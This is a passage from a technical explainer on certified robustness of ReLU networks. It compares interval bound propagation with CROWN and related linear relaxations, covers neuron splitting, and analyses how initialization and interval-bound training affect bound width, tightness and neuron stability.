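If |l| equals u, the two CROWN lines leave the same area, and descriptions differ on which one the method takes. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give y ≥ 0, while *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* gives y ≥ x. The choice matters on the interval [−1, 1] (own calculation):

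| Enclosure | Limit from below | Area | Lowest output allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepZ | y ≥ x/2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| CROWN with y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CROWN with y ≥ x | y ≥ x | 1 | −1 |
| IBP box | y ≥ 0 | 2 | 0 |

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but two of these enclosures include negative outputs. Although the box has the largest area, its minimum output is correct. Dropping one side of the triangle allows some of the negative values that clipping removes.

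These errors can add up. Suppose a network sums 100 ReLUs, each with its own independent input in [−1, 1]. IBP ignores correlations between inputs, but there are none here, so it gives the exact range, [0, 100]. DeepZ gives [−50, 100], and CROWN with y ≥ x gives [−100, 100] (own calculation).

By contrast, CROWN is exact for every b in the two-neuron network above. DeepZ's upper bound is also exact, but its lower bound is too low by |b|(1 − |b|), which is at most 0.25, when b is between −1 and 1. At b = −0.5, the true output range is [0, 0.5], DeepZ gives [−0.25, 0.5], and IBP gives [0, 1] (own calculation). DeepZ's interval is narrower than IBP's there, even though its lower bound is looser.

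Choosing the line that leaves the smallest area at each neuron is therefore only a heuristic. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) likewise notes that lines that are optimal for one neuron may not give the tightest bound on the network's output.

### When lines are never looser than the box

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves that the output bounds of CROWN, a linear method, are never looser than IBP's if two conditions hold. First, the activation function must never decrease, which is true of the ReLU. Second, at every neuron, the lines CROWN uses to bound the activation must be at least as tight over the whole interval [l, u] as the two flat lines at heights ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

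The proof has two steps. First, if CROWN uses those two flat lines at every neuron, it computes exactly the IBP bounds, so IBP is a special case of CROWN. Second, tighter lines give bounds that are at least as tight.

For an unstable ReLU, the second condition allows only one lower line, y = 0 (own calculation). The line must be at least 0 on the whole interval, and at x = 0 it must not exceed the ReLU, which is 0 there. The upper line can be the chord, since it never rises above u. For stable neurons, both lines match the ReLU. Lyu and colleagues call this the tight strategy. They call the usual CROWN choice, which compares |l| with u, the adaptive strategy. The adaptive strategy breaks the condition whenever it picks y = x as the lower line.

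Networks trained with IBP show how much this can matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks with IBP and then verified each one in three ways. One was the convex adversarial polytope (CAP), a method by Wong and Kolter that uses the same parallel lines as DeepZ. The verified errors were:

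| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP could certify a network on nearly 90% of images, while CAP could prove almost nothing about the same network. The gap is small at small radii and grows quickly as the radius increases.

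Lyu and colleagues trace the problem to the lower lines. They tested this on an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. IBP gave a verified error of 70.10 percent and an average lower bound of 2.13 on the margin between the correct logit and the others. They also used linear bound propagation (LBP), their variant of CROWN that needs less computation and carries linear functions of the input forward through the network. With the adaptive lines, LBP gave a verified error of 100 percent and an average lower bound of about −246,000. With the tight lines, it gave 70.05 percent and 2.13. Both LBP runs used the same weights and method, so the lower lines alone account for the difference.

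These networks suit flat lines so well because of how they are trained. The IBP loss is the loss that CROWN would compute with flat lines, so training adjusts the weights until flat lines give good bounds. The loss does not keep the bounds small for a line such as y ≥ x, whose errors can grow from layer to layer.

The tight lines improved on IBP by only 0.05 percentage points here. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the many neurons in IBP-trained networks that are always off, for which every method uses the same line. In an ordinarily trained network, they found that over 95 percent of neurons were unstable, and LBP and CROWN gave bounds several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's. On such networks, the adaptive lines usually gave tighter bounds than the tight lines, although only the tight lines come with a guarantee.

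A verifier can use different lower lines at different neurons. In α-CROWN, setting α to 0 at every unstable neuron gives the tight strategy, so the best choice of α is at least as good as that strategy if both start from the same intervals. The search may not find the best choice because the problem is not convex and the slopes start from CROWN's usual heuristic. A simpler safeguard is to compute both IBP and linear bounds and keep the tighter one at each end of the interval. Since both are correct, the result is also correct, and it is never looser than IBP (own calculation).

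### How verifiers combine intervals and lines

Linear methods need values for l and u to draw the chord, so they must first compute intervals for the hidden neurons. Ehlers gets the first intervals from interval arithmetic and uses them to build a linear program with a triangle at each unstable neuron. He then minimizes and maximizes every neuron's value in that program, which gives tighter intervals and smaller triangles. He can then repeat the process with the new intervals.

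CROWN runs a separate backward pass for each layer, so its computation grows with the square of the number of layers. On the CIFAR-10 network that Lyu and colleagues tested, CROWN needed more than the 12 GB of memory on their GPU and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, a combination that takes less computation. It uses IBP to compute the intervals for all hidden neurons, then runs a single CROWN pass back from the output. They designed it for training, where the loose IBP bounds make the early phase unstable, but it also works as a verifier. On a small MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP, 0.027 for LBP and 0.25 for full CROWN. They also proved that, with the tight lines, CROWN-IBP and LBP are never looser than IBP, and full CROWN is never looser than CROWN-IBP or LBP.

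Luna, the verifier by LeCates and Wu, uses intervals to decide where lines are needed. It first runs IBP through the whole network and sorts the neurons into stable and unstable. It then runs backward CROWN passes to tighten the intervals of the unstable neurons, skipping layers that have none and layers where IBP is certain to be exact, such as a first linear layer applied directly to the input. A final pass from the output gives the bounds. In its CROWN-IBP mode, Luna omits the intermediate passes.

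The IBP bounds of a stable neuron can be looser than CROWN's, although LeCates and Wu justify the shortcut by writing that these bounds are already as tight. In the two-neuron network with b = 1.5, the sum y₁ + y₂ is always 3. If it feeds another ReLU, IBP gives that neuron the interval [1, 5] and correctly labels it stably active, while CROWN would give [3, 3] (own calculation). The shortcut still does no harm in the backward pass, because the relaxation of a stable neuron is exact even when its IBP interval is loose. For an active neuron, the relaxation is the line y = x whatever the interval.

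Mislabelling a stable neuron as unstable adds no error in IBP, but in a linear method it replaces an exact line with a loose enclosure. Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 2), still with b = 1.5. Its pre-activation is always 1, but IBP gives [−1, 3], so the neuron looks unstable. CROWN-IBP draws a chord over that interval and bounds the output by [1, 1.5]. Full CROWN first tightens the interval to [1, 1], which shows that the neuron is active, and gets the exact output of 1. IBP bounds the output by [0, 3] (own calculation).

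### Splitting an unstable neuron into cases

When the bounds are too loose for a proof, a verifier can divide the problem and try to prove each part separately, which is called branch and bound. It can cut the input region into smaller boxes, or it can pick an unstable neuron and treat two cases, one in which the neuron's pre-activation is at most zero and one in which it is at least zero. That neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so a linear relaxation of it is exact.

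A box gains much less from the split. In the inactive case, the output interval shrinks from [0, u] to [0, 0]. In the active case, the pre-activation lies in [0, u] instead of [l, u], but the output interval is still [0, u] because clipping had already removed the part below zero. Assuming that the neuron is active therefore doesn't tighten IBP's bounds unless we carry the assumption back to the input and recompute the other neurons.

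The two-neuron network with b = 0.5 shows both effects. Here the true range of y₁ + y₂ is [1, 1.5], and we split the neuron that computes y₁ (own calculation):

| Case | Inputs x that satisfy it | IBP bounds if only y₁ changes | IBP bounds if the input interval shrinks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | [−1, 1] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| y₁ inactive | [−1, −0.5] | [0, 1.5] | [1, 1.5] |
| y₁ active | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 3] | [0, 2.5] |

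Carrying the constraint back makes the inactive case exact and improves the active one, which is still loose. If we also split the other neuron, then when both are active, x lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the sum is always 1, yet IBP gives [0, 2] even on this smaller input interval. No neurons are unstable here, so all of the excess comes from IBP ignoring the correlation between the active neurons. A linear method gets exactly 1 because x cancels in the sum.

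Sometimes the constraints contradict each other. With b = −0.5, y₁ can be positive only if x is above 0.5, and y₂ only if x is below −0.5. A verifier that carries both constraints back to the input finds that no x satisfies both, so it discards the case where both neurons are active. Without that step, IBP would keep bounding a case that can't occur (own calculation).

If a network has only one input, x, splitting an unstable neuron in the first layer always narrows the interval for x. Splitting may not narrow any input's interval if the neuron is in a later layer or the network has more inputs. *Learning to Split* (2025) has an example network in which splitting a neuron yields only the relation x₁ ≤ x₂ in one case and x₁ ≥ x₂ in the other. If both inputs have the same interval, each case covers half of a square. The smallest box around either half is the whole square (own calculation),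 so a box around the inputs can't express the constraint.

Linear methods also need an extra step to use split constraints. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that a plain pass of linear bounds can't use a split, because it bounds each neuron independently. β-CROWN solves this by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split constraint to the backward pass. Every non-negative β gives correct bounds, so the verifier can search for the values that make the bounds tightest.

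In practice, verifiers often apply this only to the output. The verifier of De Palma and colleagues never updates the intervals of hidden neurons after a split, and *Clip-and-Verify* reports that existing implementations of β-CROWN also keep them fixed, because recomputing them for every case takes too much computation. The chords then stay as wide as they were before the split, even where the constraint would allow smaller triangles.

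*Clip-and-Verify* carries the constraint back to the input and from there to the hidden neurons. Before any splitting, linear bound propagation has already bounded each neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's input. If a case assumes a neuron is active, that neuron's linear upper bound must be at least zero, which is a linear constraint on the input. The verifier can use this constraint in two ways.

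Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. For each input, the algorithm sets the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy and finds the range this input can still take. With x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, neither input can be below 0.5, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area (own calculation). The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons on the smaller box. For one example network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while a full recomputation took 10 seconds.

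Complete clipping also helps when the box can't shrink. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], the constraint is x₁ ≥ x₂, and another neuron has the pre-activation 2x₁ − x₂. On the whole square its minimum is −1. The algorithm adds a multiple of the constraint and minimizes

2x₁ − x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁)

over the square. The added term is never positive where the constraint holds, so the result is a correct lower bound for any β ≥ 0. With β = 0 it is −1. With β = 1 the expression reduces to x₁, and the bound rises to 0, so the neuron is stably active in this case (own calculation). For a single constraint, the best β comes from sorting a list of candidate values, one per input, with no need for a general solver.

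Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks from the international neural network verification competition. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark where the verifier splits neurons, adding the method to β-CROWN raised verified accuracy from 59.5 to 63.0 percent. The same constraint-based clipping also works when the verifier splits the input region. On one such benchmark, lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. On another, nn4sys, complete clipping roughly halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, whereas relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds.

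## Bound width and tightness in networks with random weights

The small networks so far had weights chosen to make one effect visible. Large networks are easiest to analyze before training, when their weights are random. Training software draws each starting weight from a distribution centred on zero, following a rule called the initialization. Since this distribution is known, we can calculate the average width of the IBP bounds at each layer and compare the bounds with the smallest correct box.

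### Why a ReLU layer halves the expected width

At initialization, a ReLU layer halves the expected width of its intervals, regardless of the size of the input box. Shi and colleagues prove this for layers that have no bias and whose weights are independent and symmetric around zero.

Consider one neuron whose pre-activation interval [l, u] has centre c and radius r. The affine rule computes r from the absolute values of the incoming weights and c from the weights themselves. If we flip the sign of every incoming weight, r stays the same, c becomes −c, and the interval becomes [−u, −l]. Under a symmetric distribution, this mirror image is exactly as likely as the original neuron, so we can pair them up and add the widths that the two pass:

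- If one is stably active, the other is stably inactive. The active one passes its whole width, u − l, and the inactive one passes nothing.
- If one is unstable, so is the other. The original passes u and its mirror image passes −l.

Either way, the pair's total width after the ReLU is u − l, half of the 2(u − l) before it. For example, [−1, 2] and [−2, 1] have a total width of 6 before the ReLU and widths of 2 and 1 after it, for a total of 3 (own calculation).

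Shi and colleagues do the same calculation with an integral. They fix the interval's width Δ and average over its centre c. After the ReLU, an active neuron's interval has width Δ, an inactive one's 0, and an unstable one's c + Δ/2. The term c averages to zero over the unstable neurons, and active neurons are as likely as inactive ones, so the average width is Δ/2.

The argument also works with a random bias that is symmetric around zero, because we can flip its sign along with the weights. It fails if a fixed bias pushes most pre-activations to one side of zero (own calculation).

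In a random network, the ReLU is expected to pass half of the total interval width, however many neurons are unstable. If the input box is very small, almost no neurons are unstable, and half the neurons pass their full width while the other half pass none. If the box is very large, nearly every neuron is unstable and passes a share of 1/2 + c/(2r), where c is the centre of its interval and r the radius. This share averages one half because c is as often negative as positive. For a case in between, suppose that all intervals have the same width and that 30 percent of the neurons are active, 30 percent inactive and 40 percent unstable. The active neurons pass 30 percent of the total width and the unstable ones pass 20 percent, for a total of 50 percent (own calculation).

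The width ratio of a layer is the total bound width after its ReLUs divided by the total bound width before them. In a wide, fully connected layer with random weights, the ratio is close to one half even for a single draw of the weights, because it averages over many independent neurons (own calculation).

Shi and colleagues observe that almost all neurons are unstable at the start of training. Without biases, instability spreads easily from one layer to the next. If every neuron in a layer is unstable, each output has an interval of the form [0, u]. A neuron in the next layer then gets its lower bound from its negative weights alone and its upper bound from its positive weights alone, so it can only be stable if all its weights have the same sign. With just ten incoming weights, the chance of that is 1 in 512 (own calculation).

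### How fast the bounds widen

The growth per layer follows from the halving result. Let n be the number of inputs to each neuron in a layer, and let E|W| be the average absolute value of a weight. The affine rule adds up n input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight, so on average it multiplies the width by n·E|W|. The ReLU before it has already halved the width. From one layer's pre-activations to the next, the expected width therefore grows by a factor of

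(n/2)·E|W|.

Shi and colleagues call this factor the difference gain. In a convolutional layer, n is the number of input channels times the number of positions in the filter, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has n = 576.

They calculated the factor for several common initializations and measured it in a seven-layer convolutional network, averaging over 100 random draws. Two of the formulas printed in their paper do not match the measured values, so the table gives formulas that do (own calculation for Xavier Gaussian and Kaiming uniform):

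| Initialization | Growth per layer | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | √n/4 | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | √(n/(2π)) | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Orthogonal | no simple formula | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | √(n/π) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Kaiming, uniform | √(6n)/4 | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |

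Xavier and Kaiming initialization are named after Xavier Glorot and Kaiming He, who designed them for ordinary training. The first row matches PyTorch's default for linear layers, which draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their average absolute value is 1/(2√n), and multiplying this by n/2 gives √n/4.

With this default and n = 576, the affine layer multiplies the width by 12, and the ReLU reduces that factor to 6. Clipping could fully offset the widening only if n were 16 or less (own calculation).

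These initializations widen the bounds because they are designed to keep ordinary activations at a stable size. An activation is a sum of n terms with random signs. The terms largely cancel, so the sum grows only like √n, and weights of about 1/√n keep it stable. The radius of an interval is a sum of n absolute values, which cannot cancel, so it grows like n. With weights of about 1/√n, the radius still grows by about √n.

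The growth factors multiply with depth. The seven-layer network has five ReLU layers between the first convolution and the last hidden layer. If the width grows at each step by the expected factor in the first row of the table, it increases about 117,000-fold. Without the halving at each ReLU layer, it would increase about 3.8 million-fold. With Gaussian Kaiming weights, it increases about 6.9 million-fold even with the halving (own calculation).

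Bounds grow faster at initialization with Kaiming weights than with Xavier weights, and Shi and colleagues found that the network starting from Kaiming weights also had higher verified error after training. They trained it with IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 160 epochs, and the verified error was 67.01 percent with Xavier weights and 68.07 percent with Kaiming weights.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) finds the same exponential growth in a deep, narrow network after training, and finds that removing weights or whole neurons suppresses it. This fits the formula, because with fewer connections the affine rule adds up fewer absolute values. Tsay notes that a penalty on the absolute values of the weights also narrows IBP bounds, although it does not account for how the widths build up from layer to layer.

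### An initialization that stops the growth

For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π), so the growth per layer is nσ/√(2π). Shi and colleagues set this to 1 and solve for the standard deviation:

σ = √(2π)/n.

They call the result IBP initialization. They measured growth of 1.01 at n = 27 and 1.00 at the three larger values of n.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so their bound widths also add. If the layer leaves the width unchanged, the connection doubles it. Dividing the weights after the connection by two corrects for this.

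IBP initialization makes the weights much smaller than usual, which shrinks the ordinary activations. Each layer multiplies their variance by (n/2)·σ², which equals π/n here. At n = 576, their standard deviation therefore falls to about 7 percent of its previous value at each layer (own calculation from the formula in Shi and colleagues). Shi and colleagues show that the variance of the bounds does not vanish in this way.

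Their derivation also leaves out batch normalization, which most networks in certified training use. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each layer's outputs to a stable mean and variance, usually using statistics from unperturbed inputs. If small weights have made the outputs small, it scales them up again and widens the bounds with them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and measure how much of the benefit remains. In the first epoch of training, the logarithm of the last layer's width relative to the input's was 16.29 without IBP initialization and 11.56 with it. If the logarithm is natural, the relative width was more than 100 times smaller with IBP initialization (own calculation). Within the first five epochs, the gap narrowed, with values of 11.90 without it and 11.24 with it.

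This initialization has become standard. *CTBENCH* (2024), a software library and benchmark for certified training, uses it for every certified method and uses Kaiming initialization only for adversarial training.

### Measuring tightness in a linear network

A wide IBP interval may be loose, or the network's output may really vary that much. To separate the two, we need propagation tightness, the width of the smallest correct output box divided by the width of the IBP box. Mao and colleagues first study it in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. Such a network computes a product of weight matrices, and both boxes have simple formulas. For input radii ε, the output radii are:

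- smallest correct box: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε
- IBP box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

The calculations for the smallest box and for IBP differ only in when we take absolute values. For the smallest box, we multiply the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation. Tightness has one value for each output.

Suppose two hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output adds them. The output equals 2x₁, so its true radius is 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and the output a radius of 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5 (own calculation).

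In a two-layer linear network, each path from an input to an output passes through one hidden neuron and contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact on every input box only if the products for any given input and output never have opposite signs. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but they severely limit what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues show that the condition is strict even when negative weights are allowed. If it holds, and all the weights and all the entries in the product of the two weight matrices are nonzero, then the signs in one row and one column of that product determine all the others. In a 10-by-10 matrix, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

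Random weights are far from satisfying this condition. Let a two-layer linear network have d hidden neurons and independent Gaussian weights centred on zero. We can follow one input to one output:

1. IBP adds the absolute values of d products. If the weights have standard deviation 1, each absolute product averages 2/π, so the total averages 2d/π.
2. The smallest box adds the signed products and then takes the absolute value of the sum. Because the signs are random, the result averages only about √(2d/π).
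3. Dividing the second by the first gives about √(π/(2d)).

The exact formula of Mao and colleagues is

τ(d) = √π·Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d·Γ(d/2)),

where τ is the tightness and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. (They divide one expected radius by the other, which can differ from averaging the ratio over many networks.) The current version of their paper comes with proofs formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

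| Hidden neurons d | Exact τ(d) | √(π/(2d)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.253 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.396 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

IBP is exact with one hidden neuron because there is nothing to cancel. With 500 hidden neurons, the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the smallest correct box. These results are my own calculations, except for the exact value at 500.

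Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove that a linear network with L layers has a tightness of at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the width of its narrowest hidden layer. For six layers with 500 neurons in each hidden layer, this limit is about 0.00018. The true tightness is lower because the proof groups the layers in pairs and counts only the loss within each pair. With Gaussian weights, each layer changes the length of the vector it receives by an independent random factor, so the exact tightness is the product of τ(d) over all hidden layers. For the same six-layer network, which has five hidden layers, it is about 0.00000055, which makes the IBP box about 1.8 million times too wide (own calculation).

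### Why ReLUs raise the tightness by √2

Mao and colleagues define tightness for a ReLU network locally, around a given input, because no single product of matrices describes the network for all inputs. They use the tiny boxes described earlier, on which every neuron is stable and the network is affine. On such a box, we can set the weights into each inactive neuron to zero and use the same two formulas as before.

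The local tightness can differ greatly between two inputs to the same network. One example is the earlier network with output ReLU(x + b) + ReLU(−x + b) when b = 0.5. At x = 0 both neurons are active and x cancels in the sum, so the true output is constant near x = 0 and the local tightness is 0. At x = 0.8 only the first neuron is active, and the local tightness is 1 (own calculation).

With random weights, ReLUs make IBP tighter relative to the smallest box. Take a network with one hidden layer of d ReLU neurons, no biases and Gaussian weights, and fix any input other than zero:

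1. Each hidden neuron is active with probability one half, because flipping the signs of its incoming weights flips the sign of its pre-activation.
2. The IBP radius is a sum of absolute products, one for each active neuron. About half of the terms disappear, so the expected radius halves. This is the halving result for a tiny box.
3. The smallest correct radius comes from a sum of signed products over the same active neurons. Its typical size is proportional to the square root of the number of terms, so losing half of them shrinks it only by a factor of √2.
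4. The ratio of the smallest radius to the IBP radius therefore rises by a factor of 2/√2 = √2.

In the third step, the products cancel as much as before because the second-layer weights have random signs of their own. This holds even though knowing that a neuron is active tells us something about the signs of its incoming weights.

The factor of √2 is the limit as the network gets wider. Mao and colleagues give an exact formula for finite width, in which the number of active neurons follows a binomial distribution. The factor is 1 for a single hidden neuron and 1.14 for two (own calculation from their formula). At a width of 500, the tightness rises from 0.056 to 0.079, about the same as in a linear network with 250 hidden neurons (own calculation).

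They checked the factor by simulation on MNIST. A fully connected network with two layers gave 1.4167 ± 0.0059, and a convolutional one gave 1.4228 ± 0.0368, compared with a theoretical value of about 1.4142. The convolutional result is useful because such networks do not fully meet the assumptions of the proof, since they reuse the same weights at many positions. They also found that tightness in a deeper convolutional ReLU network with random weights falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as in linear networks.

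The factor of √2 comes entirely from inactive neurons, which remove terms that IBP would otherwise add without cancellation. Clipping contributes nothing, because the boxes in this analysis are too small to make any neuron unstable. On larger boxes, the halving result still gives the expected IBP width, but the √2 result no longer determines how much the smallest correct box shrinks.

### Width and tightness side by side

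Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the width of the bounds but not their tightness. The IBP box and the smallest correct box both scale by that number, so their ratio stays the same. IBP initialization is essentially such a rescaling, so it stops the growth in width without improving tightness.

The following comparison is for 500 hidden ReLU neurons, Gaussian weights and a box small enough that every neuron is stable. It shows how the widths change from the first layer's pre-activations, where IBP is exact, to the second layer's (own calculation):

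| | Kaiming | IBP initialization |
|---|---|---|
| IBP width multiplied by | 12.6 | 1 |
| True width multiplied by | 1 | 0.079 |
| Tightness after the second layer | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The IBP interval ends up 12.6 times as wide as the true interval with both Kaiming weights and IBP initialization. With Kaiming weights, the true width stays steady while the IBP width grows, whereas with IBP initialization, the IBP width stays steady while the true width shrinks.

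Mao and colleagues found a similar contrast in larger networks with IBP initialization. They compared tightness with the inverse of the loss computed from IBP bounds. As they added layers, tightness fell exponentially but the inverse loss rose slightly. As they widened the layers, tightness fell polynomially and the inverse loss hardly changed. A network can therefore have a low IBP loss at initialization even when its bounds are extremely loose.

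In a network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number also leaves the set of inputs that IBP certifies unchanged. Both ends of every later interval are multiplied by the same number, so the upper bound on each logit difference keeps its sign, and these signs determine whether IBP certifies an input (own calculation).

Any benefit must therefore come from how the network trains afterwards, and there the evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues tested IBP initialization with and without two extra penalties in the early phase of training, one on growing bound widths and one on an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. These are the verified errors on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, for seven-layer networks with batch normalization after every hidden layer:

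| Initialization | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | No | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| IBP | No | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| Xavier | Yes | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| IBP | Yes | 68.81% | 65.58% |

Without the penalties, IBP initialization helped slightly in the short runs and hurt in the long ones. With the penalties, it reduced the verified error by 0.48 and 0.76 percentage points. Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller activations may harm early training, when ε is still small and certified training is close to ordinary training. They report a clearer benefit in a deeper network on TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images. The bounds explode more severely there under standard initialization.

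## How training with interval bounds changes neuron states

During certified training, almost all neurons go from unstable to stable, and by the end most of them are off for any given image. This happens because an IBP loss affects the three neuron states very differently.

### Why training switches neurons off

The effect is easiest to see in the last hidden layer. For an image of class t, the proof requires a positive lower bound, which we call the certified margin, on the logit difference yₜ − yᵢ for every wrong class i. For each neuron in this layer, let v be its weight to yₜ minus its weight to yᵢ. The neuron contributes v times its post-ReLU lower bound to this margin if v is positive, and v times its post-ReLU upper bound if v is negative.

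The following intervals all have width 3 (own calculation):

| State | Interval before the ReLU | Contribution if v = 2 | Contribution if v = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stably inactive | [−4, −1] | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | [−1, 2] | 0 | −4 |
| Stably active | [1, 4] | 2 | −8 |

Only an active neuron can raise the correct class's margin. An unstable neuron has a lower bound of zero after clipping, so it either subtracts |v|u from the margin or contributes nothing.

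Switching off an unstable neuron therefore never lowers the certified margin. This is true in earlier layers too, because the neuron's output interval shrinks from [0, u] to [0, 0], and a smaller box never gives looser IBP bounds. Switching off an active neuron can lower the margin, because [0, 0] lies outside [l, u] when l is positive. So a network that classifies well has to keep some neurons active (own calculation).

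The gradient has the same bias, because an unstable neuron's output interval, [0, u], depends on u but not on l. In the last hidden layer, the derivative of the margin with respect to u is v if v is negative and zero if v is positive, while the derivative with respect to l is zero. A training step on this margin can therefore lower u, but the gradient has no term for raising l. With v = 2, the neuron would become useful if l rose above zero, but the gradient doesn't reflect this until l has crossed zero.

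Since u = c + r, a training step can lower u by lowering the centre or shrinking the radius. If the centre is positive and the radius shrinks enough, the neuron may become active. If u falls below zero first, both derivatives become zero, and this image no longer affects the neuron's incoming weights. Other images can still change those weights if u is positive for them.

A neuron's v also changes sign when the true class and the wrong class are swapped. For example, a neuron with v = 2 on cat images, when dog is the wrong class, has v = −2 on dog images, when cat is the wrong class. If the neuron is unstable on both, it adds nothing to the cat margins and lowers the dog margins, so only the dog images affect its upper bound, which they push down (own calculation).

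In the extreme case, the whole last hidden layer switches off, and the logits equal the biases whatever the input. With ten classes and equal biases, the cross-entropy loss is then ln 10, or about 2.3, at every ε. If the bounds are so loose that all nine certified margins are −4, the loss is about 6.2, so switching the layer off would cut it by more than half, even though the network could no longer tell any two images apart (own calculation). Such a network would be a degenerate solution, and Shi and colleagues report that certified training without a long warm-up can easily diverge or get stuck in one.

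Warm-up starts with an ordinary loss and gradually raises ε from zero to its target. While ε is small, many neurons can be stably active and contribute evidence. Many methods also keep some of the ordinary loss during this phase. That term uses the unperturbed image, so its gradient passes through any neuron that is active for that image, even an unstable one.

### How many neurons end up inactive

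Shi and colleagues measured neuron states in a seven-layer convolutional network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They varied batch normalization, which consists of centring (subtracting the mean) and scaling (dividing by the standard deviation). The unstable shares are what remains after subtracting the other two (own calculation):

| Centring | Scaling | Active | Inactive | Unstable | Verified error |
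|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.4% | 90.6% | 2.1% | 69.9% |
| Yes | No | 13.5% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 68.1% |
| No | Yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 2.7% | 67.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 2.8% | 65.6% |

With full batch normalization, the share of active neurons nearly triples and the verified error falls by 4.3 percentage points. Few neurons are unstable in any of the four networks, so the networks differ mainly in their proportions of active and inactive neurons.

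Centring helps because it moves the intervals towards zero, so more of them can end up on the positive side. The benefit of scaling is less obvious, but Shi and colleagues conjecture that it makes the network easier to optimize, so training is less likely to lower the loss by switching neurons off.

Batch normalization may not account for the whole improvement in verified error. The network with full batch normalization has the same standard and verified errors as the paper's complete method, which also uses IBP initialization and two warm-up penalties. The network without it does not match any configuration in the main ablation, and the paper does not specify whether that network used the penalties. In a cleaner comparison, using plain IBP without the other additions, full batch normalization lowered the verified error from 69.43 to 67.01 percent.

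The placement of the normalization also matters. Adding it only after the convolutional layers gave 69.21 percent, hardly better than using none. Most of the gain came from also adding it after the hidden fully connected layer. This is the last hidden layer, where an unstable neuron can never count as evidence, so keeping some neurons active there would plausibly help (own interpretation).

### Balancing active and inactive neurons

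One of the two warm-up penalties of Shi and colleagues acts directly on this imbalance. For each layer, they compute two ratios from the centres of the pre-activation intervals:

- α is the sum of the active neurons' centres divided by the sum of the inactive neurons' centres, with the sign of the latter reversed.
- β is the sum of the active neurons' squared distances from the layer's mean centre, divided by the same sum for the inactive neurons.

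The penalty for a layer is

max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, τ − min(β, 1/β)),

where τ = 0.5 is a tolerance. (This τ has nothing to do with propagation tightness.) The penalty is zero if both ratios lie between 0.5 and 2. Shi and colleagues average it over the layers and divide by τ.

It measures the balance between what active and inactive neurons contribute, not how many there are of each. Suppose a layer has 40 active neurons centred at 2 and 60 inactive neurons centred at −1. Then α = 1.33 and β = 1.5, so there is no penalty. With 10 active and 90 inactive neurons at the same centres, α = 0.22 and β = 9, and both penalty terms are positive (own calculation).

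The penalty uses the centres of the pre-ReLU bounds, so it has a gradient even at inactive neurons and can change weights for which the IBP loss no longer has one. It applies only during warm-up, and its coefficient falls to zero as ε reaches its target. The other penalty, on tightness, applies when the average width of a layer's bounds grows too large relative to that of the first layer.

Their ablation separates the two. All of these networks use full batch normalization and IBP initialization, and each figure is the mean of five runs:

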